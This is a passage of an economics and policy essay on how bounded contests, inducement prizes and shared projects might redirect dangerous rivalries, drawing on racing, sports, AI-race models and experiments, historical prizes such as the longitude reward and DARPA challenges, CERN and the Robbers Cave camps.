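But splitting the contest into small rounds changes what a player can gain from a dangerous shortcut. Suppose that skipping the brake checks raises a driver's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, but the risk of a crash carries an average loss of 4. In a single contest worth 100, the shortcut gains the driver 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, which is more than the loss. In a small round worth 5, it gains only 0.5, so the driver is better off doing the checks. The shortcut is worth taking only if winning is worth more than 40.

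The single contest also traps both drivers. If both skip the checks, each has an even chance of winning but is 4 worse off than if both had done them. Yet neither wants to be the only one doing the checks, because that driver would win only 40 percent of the time.

This result assumes that the downside of the shortcut doesn't shrink with the stake. That is reasonable for brakes, since a crash hurts as much in a small round as in a final. It would be wrong for a fine set at 4 percent of the prize, which would come to only 0.2 in a small round and deter nobody. It would also be wrong for a hidden change to the engine that costs 4 once and helps in all 20 rounds, because the driver would gain 10 in total, as in the single contest.

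### When an early win carries over

The stakes of a small round also grow if its winner gets an advantage in the next. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), a player's stake in a round is how much more that player can expect from the whole contest after winning the round than after losing it. The prize for the round may be only a small part of that difference.

Suppose the winner of the first round attracts a sponsor, buys a better engine and then has a 0.7 chance of winning each of the other 19 rounds. Winning the first round is now worth its own prize of 5 plus 19 × 5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 38 from the later rounds, or 43 in total. (Both players put the same effort, 1.05, into each later round, so it cancels out.) Each player puts 10.75 of effort into the first round instead of 1.25, and the shortcut is just worth taking. If the first winner gets every later prize automatically,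 the stake rises to 100 and the first round decides the whole season.

| Contest | Stake in this round | Gain from the shortcut | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 100 | 10 | +6 |
| One of 20 separate rounds | 5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| First of 20, and winning it raises later chances to 0.7 | 43 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| First of 20, and its winner gets all later prizes | 100 | 10 | +6 |

An early lead need not decide the contest. In the model in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, chance affects every battle, so a player who has fallen behind keeps trying until the end and sometimes recovers.

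Later rounds also let an organiser punish cheats. Each separate round is worth 1.25 to a player on average, 2.5 in winnings minus 1.25 in effort. A cheat who is banned after the first round misses the remaining 19, worth 23.75 in total. Even if the shortcut had no other drawback, a 3 percent chance of a ban would outweigh the gain of 0.5. The threat weakens as fewer rounds remain, and a single decisive race has no later rounds to ban anyone from. A ban is also a weaker deterrent for a player who is already losing. If the first win carries over, the loser expects only 0.45 from each later round, compared with the leader's 2.45. Somebody must also be able to enforce the ban, which is easy at a drag strip but very hard among great powers.

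### Close rivals in bounded sports

These calculations count only the prize, but rivals may care far more about beating each other. If Anna would give 35 for the pleasure of beating Ben in particular, a round with a prize of 5 is worth 40 to her, and she may as well skip the brake checks.

Formula One drivers seem more likely to collide when they are close in status. *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers* (Piezunka, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers 732 races between 1970 and 2014, with 506 collisions between two drivers that forced at least one of them to retire. The researchers treated two drivers as close in status if both had beaten, and lost to, the same other drivers that season. The link between close status and collisions held when they allowed for the drivers' places on the starting grid and their championship points. It also held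 when they compared the same pair at different times, so the reason isn't just that some drivers are always aggressive. In the simplest comparison, the odds of ever colliding were more than ten times as high for the most similar pairs as for the least similar. Collisions were still rare, at about one for every 380 times that a given pair started the same race.

The effect was clear among drivers of similar age, among more successful drivers, late in the season and in safe weather. It was not clear in the opposite conditions, but that doesn't establish a real difference, especially for weather, since there are fewer wet races to study. Still, the pattern fits the idea that drivers weigh risks against rewards, taking fewer chances with each other when a crash is more likely to kill them and more when points from earlier races have raised the stakes of the current one.

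A ban also deters drivers least in the last race of the season. Michael Schumacher led Jacques Villeneuve by one point before the final race of 1997 and steered into him when Villeneuve tried to pass. The collision put Schumacher out of the race, and Villeneuve won the title. The authorities removed Schumacher from that year's standings but let him race the next season.

In *Whatever it takes*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) define a rival as someone against whom winning matters more because of a shared history, whatever the material stakes. They counted referees' cards in 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league. Matches between clubs from the same city averaged 6.03 yellow cards and 0.50 red cards, compared with 4.25 and 0.33 in other matches. Referees may be stricter at these matches, so the researchers also ran experiments.

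In one of these, students at Ohio State University could lie to a student from another university to earn 80 cents instead of 40. Twelve of the 24 who thought they were dealing with the University of Michigan, their great rival, lied, compared with five of the 41 paired with Berkeley or Virginia. In another experiment, participants imagined owning a car dealership and selling equipment to a competitor. About 56 percent deceived an old rival about a competing offer, compared with 33 percent who deceived a newcomer. The difference came mostly from vague exaggeration, as outright lies about the amount of the offer were nearly as common with the newcomer. A follow-up, *Going for it on fourth down* (2018), found in archival records and a laboratory experiment that rivalry also makes people take more risks.

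Limiting the prize therefore doesn't limit how much the rivals feel is at stake, and an organiser who pairs evenly matched old enemies should expect some cheating. But a bounded contest does limit the damage. Two extra yellow cards in a derby are tolerable, and both clubs will be playing again the following week. Kilduff and colleagues also note that companies that compete in several markets sometimes hold back because they fear retaliation, so a shared history can restrain rivals if each has plenty left to lose.

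### A laboratory race between AI companies

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The less careful the winner has been, the more likely a disaster becomes. The risk can also rise with the number of teams, how much they know about one another's progress, and their enmity, which is how much each team minds if another wins. Of these three factors, redirecting status rivalry would be aimed at enmity.

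Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

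The race was highly decisive because a lead of half a step won the whole prize. If both players chose Safe in all nine rounds, each earned 59 units. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe could expect about 99, even in the group with the highest risk. If both players in that group always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. A separate test of the players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

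The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In a model that gave each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the estimate was smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). People probably copy a rival's recklessness, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

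The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and a player's lead had no clear effect in their simpler models. In the most detailed model, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). That result was not significant without an adjustment for first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice rose with their lead.

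Every pair raced for the same prize under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether a bounded contest would have made the players more careful. Splitting the 100 units over the rounds would be an easy way to test this.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

An AI company may hurry for reasons other than beating its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these reasons in a model of companies that build the most capable AI. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. A company's expected payoff is

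*U* = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π)

Here *H* is the danger that builds up over the period, averaged across the companies, so the first term is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. *T* is the number of months until the company finishes, and *r* is the monthly rate at which it discounts later rewards. *B* is what every surviving company gets, Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership, and *p* is the company's chance of winning that prize. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how decisive the contest is. When κ is zero, the prize is awarded at random, and when κ is very high, the first company to finish almost always wins.

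Gan asks how much the danger would have to fall before a company accepted another month of delay. If one rule slowed every company equally, nobody's chance of winning would change, and the only cost would be a month's discounting, *r*. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals, and it counts only its own share of the danger that its delay removes. With *N* companies, it therefore demands a reduction of

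*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + (*N* − 1)κπ

where π is the leadership prize as a share of the industry's total value. These three terms are discounting, shared hazard and the contest. With three companies, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, they come to 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent a month. The total, about 8.3 percent, is 33 times what the companies would demand under a common rule.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Months taken | Probability of catastrophe |
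|---|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| No contest, but no common rule | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then chose the value of κ that produces this split. The contest term is therefore whatever is not accounted for by the other two terms. Its share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation, because each force magnifies the other. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 39 percent. If the probability of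 catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, those shares fall to 69 and 20 percent.

The model gives some idea of how much redirection would have to achieve. Lowering π from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent, about as much as halving the contest's decisiveness. But if *B* stays the same, the leadership prize must lose two-thirds of its value for π to fall that far. A new source of honour could remove only the part of the prize that is honour, and Gan's prize is commercial.

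Restraint by one company also does little to reduce the danger. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent, so it is not surprising that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Adding companies raises the pressure on each, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. With two companies, each would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 5.0 percent. With four, the required reduction is 10.6 percent.

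### Does AI have a finish line?

All this depends on how long a lead in AI would last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the argument that one country could win decisively. AI systems already help to build their successors, and if better systems speed up that work, a small lead could grow very quickly. Some analysts fear that the leading country could then find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The rival's nuclear deterrent would no longer work, and the rival could not reverse that in later rounds of the competition.

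Others doubt that a lead would be so powerful or last so long. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. Spies might also steal the leader's methods, and rivals could respond during the time that procurement and production take.

A permanent lead requires AI to improve itself quickly, rivals to fail to copy it, and the leader to turn its advantage into power before they can react. A large but temporary lead seems more likely, because less has to go right. Being first seems even less decisive among companies, because customers can switch to a better product that comes out later. In Gan's calibration, a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

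Yet people can race because they wrongly believe that an early lead will be decisive. In the 20-round example, the shortcut becomes worthwhile once a driver sees about a 37 percent chance that the first round will decide all the others. Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think the winner of such a race might lose control of its own AI and so gain nothing by finishing first. They also warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis. Good evidence that leads don't last would probably make rivals race less hard. But if it came from showing them exactly how close they are, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that it could make them less careful.

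## Do prizes and grand challenges turn ambition into useful work?

A sponsor can create a bounded contest by offering an inducement prize, a reward promised in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. Such prizes have helped to produce accurate clocks, a private spaceship and software that repairs other software. Researchers usually study whether these prizes lead to more inventions, and hardly ever whether the contestants compete less elsewhere.

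### When does a prize make sense?

Governments can also encourage invention with grants and patents. A grant pays researchers before they get results, and they normally keep the money if they fail. A patent lets an inventor charge customers a monopoly price for some years. A Nobel Prize honours past work, which the winner might well have done anyway. Kay, in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, distinguishes these "recognition" prizes from prizes that set a goal, which may work better than grants and contracts in special circumstances.

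Suppose a project would cost an inventor £1 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. An inventor who cares only about money needs a prize of more than £4 million to enter. In general, such an inventor enters if *qP* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance of winning, *P* the prize and *c* the cost. With one entrant, the sponsor saves nothing on average, because paying £4 million a quarter of the time costs as much as giving a £1 million grant every time.

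A prize helps the sponsor sort inventors by their chance of success. If trying costs £1 million, someone with a 50 percent chance would enter for anything over £2 million, while someone with a 10 percent chance would want over £10 million. An offer of £3 million attracts the first and puts off the second, even if the sponsor can't tell them apart. In theory, a prize is therefore the best choice when the sponsor can describe and test success but doesn't know who is likely to achieve it. Grants are better if good inventors can't afford to work unpaid, and patents are better if customers know more than any sponsor about what is worth inventing.

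A sponsor can offer less money if winning also brings honour. If the inventor values that honour at *H*, the condition becomes *q*(*P* + *H*) > *c*. The sponsor could then replace the £4 million with £1 million and a medal that the inventor values at £3 million.

### Harrison's watch

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. To win the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock keeping home time could win if it was off by no more than two minutes on arrival. Over a six-week voyage that meant about three seconds a day, which no clock of the time could achieve at sea.

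John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, built a watch accurate enough to find longitude at sea. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, it was only about five seconds off after 81 days. The commissioners in charge of the reward suspected this was luck and asked for a second trial, which the watch also passed. But the law required a method that was "practicable and useful" at sea, and they doubted that one handmade watch qualified. They paid Harrison half the reward after he explained how the watch worked, but wanted proof that other people could make copies before paying the rest. One commissioner, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, had worked on a rival method that used the Moon. Parliament gave Harrison most of the remaining money in 1773, when he was 80.

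Anyone could measure the error of Harrison's watch, but people could disagree about whether the watch was "useful". The commissioners had a reasonable point, since a navy needs hundreds of timekeepers, but they should have defined the term before Harrison spent decades on the problem.

The commissioners supported Harrison through those decades with payments that began in 1737, when all he had was a promising clock, and not with the promise of £20,000. These payments were effectively grants. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, conclude that the prize brought important inventors into the field, progress payments supported their research, and patents encouraged them to disclose their methods. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, counts the longitude reward among several potentially misleading case studies used to recommend prizes.

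### A spaceship and a desert race

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first team to fly a privately built three-person spaceship to a height of 100 km twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne, which Burt Rutan designed and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for, won the prize in October 2004. The 26 teams had together spent more than $100 million, according to XPRIZE's *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry*.

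The prize money alone can't explain that much spending. In Tullock's model of a contest, *n* equally able players each spend (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize. With 26 teams and $10 million, each would spend about $370,000, for a total of about $9.6 million. The teams actually spent more than ten times that total. If the model is roughly right, they valued winning at over $100 million, counting honour, future business and the pleasure of building spaceships. They may also have overestimated their chances.

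DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran its first Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles in March 2004. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the farthest any of them went was about seven miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005 on a 132-mile course. DARPA (2006) reported that 195 teams applied, up from 106, and 23 reached the final. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the runner-up. All but one of the finalists went further than any vehicle had in 2004.

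It is hard to say how much of this progress the prize caused, since sensors and computers were improving anyway, but going from seven miles to 132 in 19 months was fast. The contest also brought in people who stayed in the field. Google hired Stanley's team leader, Sebastian Thrun, who started the driverless-car project that became Waymo.

### Medals and money

The spending on the Ansari X Prize suggests that honour motivates people, but the hope of later profits could also explain it. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies contests that allow a better comparison of medals with money. The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered both at its annual farm machinery contests. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the Society made 1,986 awards.

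The researchers sorted the entries into 12 kinds of technology and examined how the number of entries of one kind changed when the Society offered more prizes for it. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money raised the number of entries by about 7 percent, while adding one medal raised it by about 12 percent. Doubling the number of cash prizes attracted 23 percent more entries, but making each prize larger did not attract more. Entrants seem to have wanted to win a prize from the Society and to have cared little about its size.

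The effect on invention is less certain. Over the full century, neither money nor medals had a detectable effect on patents. The positive results come from 1856 to 1872, when the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation and so couldn't choose to offer prizes in fields that were already busy. In those years, an extra medal was associated with about 8 percent more patents, and a doubling of prize money with less than 1 percent more. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one medal and a doubling of prize money aren't equivalent amounts of encouragement. This period provides the fairest test but much less data, and some of the medal estimates weakened when the researchers controlled for prize money.

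Medals also helped manufacturers sell machines. The average money prize was only about a third of the price of a single winning implement, whereas the Society's approval could attract buyers for years. Manufacturers may therefore have wanted medals for much the same financial reasons that they wanted prize money.

Jana Gallus ruled out that explanation in an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, reported in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017). She worked with respected volunteers to create a small award for new editors. Each month for 11 months, she screened out vandals and advertisers, then chose 150 of the remaining newcomers at random. They received a picture of an edelweiss on their personal page and a mention on a public list. The award carried no money and could hardly help anyone's career, since most editors use pseudonyms.

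The study covered 4,007 newcomers. Of those who received the award, 42 percent were active the following month, compared with 35 percent of those who did not. Some of the difference lasted for a year. Because recipients were chosen at random, this is good evidence that recognition by itself can keep people working on something useful.

Gallus's experiment is weaker evidence for competitions, because she did not promise the award in advance and nobody knew they were competing. The newcomers who missed out therefore had no reason to feel beaten. She did not randomise the higher levels of the award because people who had worked for them and failed might have become discouraged, and a public contest always leaves some people in that position.

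Honour is also a weaker incentive than a large profit. The Royal Society of Arts, an older British body, offered medals and cash but at first refused prizes for patented inventions. Khan's *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand of its prizes and finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the Society. Marginal Revolution's *18th century prizes really stimulate innovation* (2017) notes that the Society eventually called its own efforts "futile". The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a medal, which probably helps explain its better results.

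### What winners do next

The Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, goes every four years to a few mathematicians aged about 40 or younger. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared the winners with similarly accomplished mathematicians who had not won. The two groups published at similar rates before the award, but the winners published less afterwards.

In the NBER paper *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the decline in Fields medalists' output to winners taking up unfamiliar subjects. That may be good for mathematics, since a medalist can risk spending three years on an idea that fails. The study leaves out the work that younger mathematicians do in the hope of winning, which could outweigh the lost output. Borjas and Doran caution that other prizes may have different effects, particularly those won later in life.

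Still, the mathematicians in the study who won one contest, the Fields Medal, then eased off in another, for publications. Nobody expects a second Fields Medal, so a final, undisputed honour may calm a competitor more than a weekly race does. But it calms only the winner, and the mathematicians who missed out kept publishing as before.

### Folding proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, biologists have held a contest called CASP every two years to test how well people can predict these shapes.

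The organisers ask laboratories for protein structures they have worked out but not published. Contestants receive only the sequence of the protein chain and submit their predictions before the answer is public. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Call for targets*, the main public database can hold back a new structure for eight weeks for this purpose. Judges then lay each prediction over the real structure and calculate the percentage of the chain that lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The usual score is the average of these four percentages, so a prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent scores 70.

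DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in CASP in 2018, and in 2020 a new version reached a median score of about 92, close to the accuracy of experiments. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. CASP offers no large cash prize. It received $638,990 from the US National Institutes of Health in 2024, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

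CASP is a good example of a bounded contest. Another round always follows, and a team can't win by impressing the judges, because predictions are compared with the proteins' actual structures. DeepMind's lead did not shut out other teams, which built on the method it published in 2021. The organisers can also move on to harder problems. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* reports that progress in some important areas seemed to level off in 2024, and the organisers are aiming for breakthroughs in the 2026 round.

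CASP was only part of the reason AlphaFold succeeded. DeepMind had money and computers, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that decades of publicly funded experiments had produced. The contest provided a measure that everybody trusted, so DeepMind, a newcomer from outside biology, could prove that its method worked.

### Repairing software

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, applied AI to defending computers. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the task as building fully automatic systems that use language models to find and repair security flaws in real software. Seven teams won $2 million each at the semifinal in August 2024. A year later, Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million, and two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, won $3 million and $1.5 million respectively.

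In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. DARPA reports these as rates of 86 and 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent at the semifinal. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws, which makes the rates 77 and 61 percent. The higher rates match dividing by 63, the number of challenges, some of which evidently contained more than one flaw. The improvement is large with either total, though the semifinal was a different test.

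The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them, all in Java software and none in C. The average successful task cost about $152 in computing and use of AI models, which is very cheap but excludes two years of development by seven teams.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that all seven finalists agreed to release their tools for anyone to use, with four released on the day of the results. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show their technology at work in critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop. That was sensible, because the tools are useful only once people install them. The winners told CyberScoop they would put most of their prize money into further research or look for ways to sell their systems.

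The by-products can do some harm, because attackers can also download the free tools and use them to find flaws to exploit. Defenders probably gain more from the release if they use the tools quickly, but many organisations are slow to repair flaws they already know about.

### Waste, wrong goals and publicity

Several teams may spend years solving the same problem when only one can win. Scientific American reported that seven of the nine entrants for the Orteig Prize, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927 by flying from New York to Paris, spent more than the $25,000 purse. Six men died trying to win it. Staff at the X Prize foundation later wished they had offered second and third prizes, which would have reduced the losing teams' losses and might also have made dangerous shortcuts less tempting.

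Duplicated work can still be useful. DARPA wanted to compare many approaches, and it published the teams' technical papers so others could learn from them. Rival teams helped one another before the 2005 race, according to R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage*.

A goal can also be easy to state and test but still be the wrong one. The X Prize foundation wanted to make space travel affordable for everyone, and it offered its prize for reaching 100 km. Lifting a kilogram to that height takes about one megajoule, but a kilogram in orbit has about 30 megajoules from its speed alone, so a ship that won the prize was still far from able to reach orbit. Virgin Galactic based its tourist flights on the design of the winner, SpaceShipOne, but didn't carry paying passengers until 2023, and then at very high prices. SpaceX, which did make reaching orbit much cheaper, had not entered the contest and relied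 heavily on NASA contracts.

An empty desert course tested little of what driving near people requires, so DARPA held its third contest, in 2007, in a mock town with traffic. A sponsor can correct its goal this way over repeated rounds, but not with one enormous prize. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that prizes are better at encouraging refinements than breakthroughs. That seems plausible, since a sponsor would struggle to write rules for a machine that nobody has imagined.

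Some prizes go unclaimed because the goal is too hard. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society offered £1,000 for a cheap substitute for guano, the Peruvian bird droppings used as fertiliser, and Nesta records that nobody won. The failure cost the Society little, which is an advantage of prizes for the sponsor, though perhaps not for the inventors who tried.

Sponsors want prestige as well. In its report to Congress, DARPA called media coverage "an essential part of program impact" and described displaying the five finishing vehicles in the Pentagon courtyard. A sponsor that needs publicity has a reason to choose a race through the desert over better brakes for lorries, much as Kennedy preferred the Moon to desalination. DARPA spent more on staging the 2005 contest ($7.8 million) than on the prize ($2 million).

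### Did anyone leave another race?

Economists who study prizes worry about displacement. A prize may only move inventors from one project to another, and so add less to invention than it seems to. But displacement is the goal when a prize is meant to redirect a dangerous rivalry.

Brunt and colleagues tested whether prizes drew inventors away from other work by studying people who entered the agricultural contests or took out patents more than once. A prize for one kind of machine had no detectable effect on whether they switched to it from another. The 2011 version of the study concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in invention, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), says it could explain part of it. Either way, the prizes seem mostly to have added effort. The inventors who did switch only moved from, say,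 ploughs to threshing machines, so the study can't show how a prize would affect a rivalry over weapons or power.

DARPA's driving challenges also brought new people into a field more than they drew competitors away from another rivalry. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 were new, and attracting newcomers was one of the agency's stated aims.

The new skills also had military uses. Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, though the army fell far short of that target. DARPA chose the desert course to resemble a military supply route, and the maker of one finalist vehicle soon used the vehicle's technology in a driverless truck that could carry ammunition. Harrison's watch sailed to Jamaica on a warship while Britain was fighting the Seven Years' War, and better navigation also helped the navy, which had wanted the reward to be offered.

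The AI Cyber Challenge is a weaker example of redirection than it might appear, because the contestants were mostly universities and security companies. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the leading AI developers took part as collaborators and supplied models to the teams. They could gain some credit for helping without slowing their own race. A few million dollars and a trophy may attract a university laboratory, but they are very little compared with the commercial rewards for leading in AI.

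No study of these contests measured whether they weakened a rivalry elsewhere, so they may have. Researchers could apply Bertoli's method by comparing teams that narrowly reached a final with teams that narrowly missed it over the next few years. In the AI Cyber Challenge, they could check whether the successful teams moved people away from work on breaking into computers. With only seven finalists, though, that contest alone would be too small to give a clear answer.

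## Can rivals share the prestige of one scientific project?

Governments have sometimes put rivals on the same team so that they share any honour it wins, whereas even a useful prize leaves contestants trying to beat one another. The psychological case for this comes largely from the Turkish-American psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who thought hostile groups would make peace if they needed each other's help to reach something they both wanted, which he called a superordinate goal. Sherif told the Rockefeller Foundation that the experiments it was funding would verify James's idea of a moral equivalent of war (Perry, 2016, *Dirty mirror or focal lens*).

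### Two summer camps

In 1954 Sherif's team took 22 boys aged about 11 to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, in two groups that the team kept apart at first. The boys named their groups the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups then competed in a tournament with prizes only for the winners, and soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

The team first tried simply bringing the boys together. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) describe seven such meetings in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, including meals, films and Fourth of July firecrackers. Two of the meals turned into food fights. At another meeting, a Rattler noticed that his pencil was an "Eagle" brand and threw it down.

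The staff then secretly cut off the camp's water, so that both groups had to help find the fault. Later the boys pooled their money to hire a film and pulled together on a rope to start a truck. Hostility returned after the first task and faded only over the whole series. By the end, Eagles made up 36 percent of the friends the Rattlers chose, up from 6 percent, and Rattlers made up 23 percent of the friends the Eagles chose, up from 7.5 percent. Random choices would have produced about 47 and 58 percent, so the boys still preferred their own side. The groups had also begun taking turns to enter the dining hall first, a simple way to share a positional good.

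There was no comparison group that skipped the joint tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from the tournament ending. The seven failed meetings are only weak evidence against this, because they all took place within about two days.

Sherif had tried a similar experiment in 1953, at Middle Grove in New York State, and it failed. That time the boys made friends before the staff divided them into Panthers and Pythons. According to Perry, the staff offered knives to the winning team, rigged the scores and cut down the Panthers' flag. The Pythons swore on a Bible that they hadn't done it, and the Panthers believed them. A researcher then wrecked the Panthers' tent. The Panthers retaliated, but the boys soon worked out that neither group was guilty. They began tidying up together and asked whether the camp was an experiment, and Sherif called it off.

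Perry's account is partly a literary reconstruction, but it draws on the staff's notes and on interviews with people who were there. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) adds that the research team for the 1954 camp picked athletic boys because it expected them to be more competitive, and let the Eagles win because it feared the Eagles would go home if they lost.

The 1953 camp shows that a contest for a prize need not turn friends into enemies. The camp never reached the joint tasks, so it isn't evidence that they fail. The boys may also have made peace because they had a common enemy in the adults, as Mead would have expected. Sherif avoided using a common enemy in 1954 because he thought it would widen the conflict.

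Neither group of boys could leave and build its own water supply, whereas a large country can often leave a shared project and build its own. The boys also had little credit to fight over, because mending a tap brings little honour.

### CERN

The members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, needed each other to build it. European physicists wanted machines like those the Americans were using, but by about 1950 no European country would pay for them by itself. Politicians wanted visible signs of European unity. Lew Kowarski, one of the physicists who set up the laboratory, describes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) how the project came to serve both aims. Atomic energy attracted public money but also secrecy. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to benefit from its importance but did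 not involve the secrets of uranium fission.

Twelve states, including France and West Germany, signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Eastern European countries did not reply to their invitations. France and West Germany had already agreed in 1951 to pool their coal and steel, so CERN reflected their reconciliation more than it caused it. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, suspects that the United States encouraged the project partly to tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, though he admits much of this is inference.

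CERN's members could all gain status because they were also competing against outsiders. One of the first planning groups was told to explore building "the biggest machine in the world". The members could not have gained status this way if every serious rival had joined.

Soviet scientists began working with CERN in the 1960s, and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. Decades of cooperation did not prevent the war. In 2023 the experimental teams withheld shared credit from Russian institutes by leaving them off the author lists of papers. CERN ended its agreement with Russia in November 2024, though it kept a separate one with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

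### Americans and Russians in space

On 20 September 1963 President Kennedy asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and suggested that Americans and Russians go together. The Soviet foreign minister called the speech "very good" (Smith, 1963, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*). Kennedy also had practical reasons, including growing doubts about the cost, which Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal* describes. In November he told NASA to prepare for cooperation, but he died within two weeks. Congress then barred spending on a joint landing without its consent, and the Soviet government never formally accepted the proposal.

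The offer came after the Cuban missile crisis and the test-ban treaty, so it was a result of better relations. It was also a weak way to satisfy national pride, because if both countries landed together, neither would have beaten the other.

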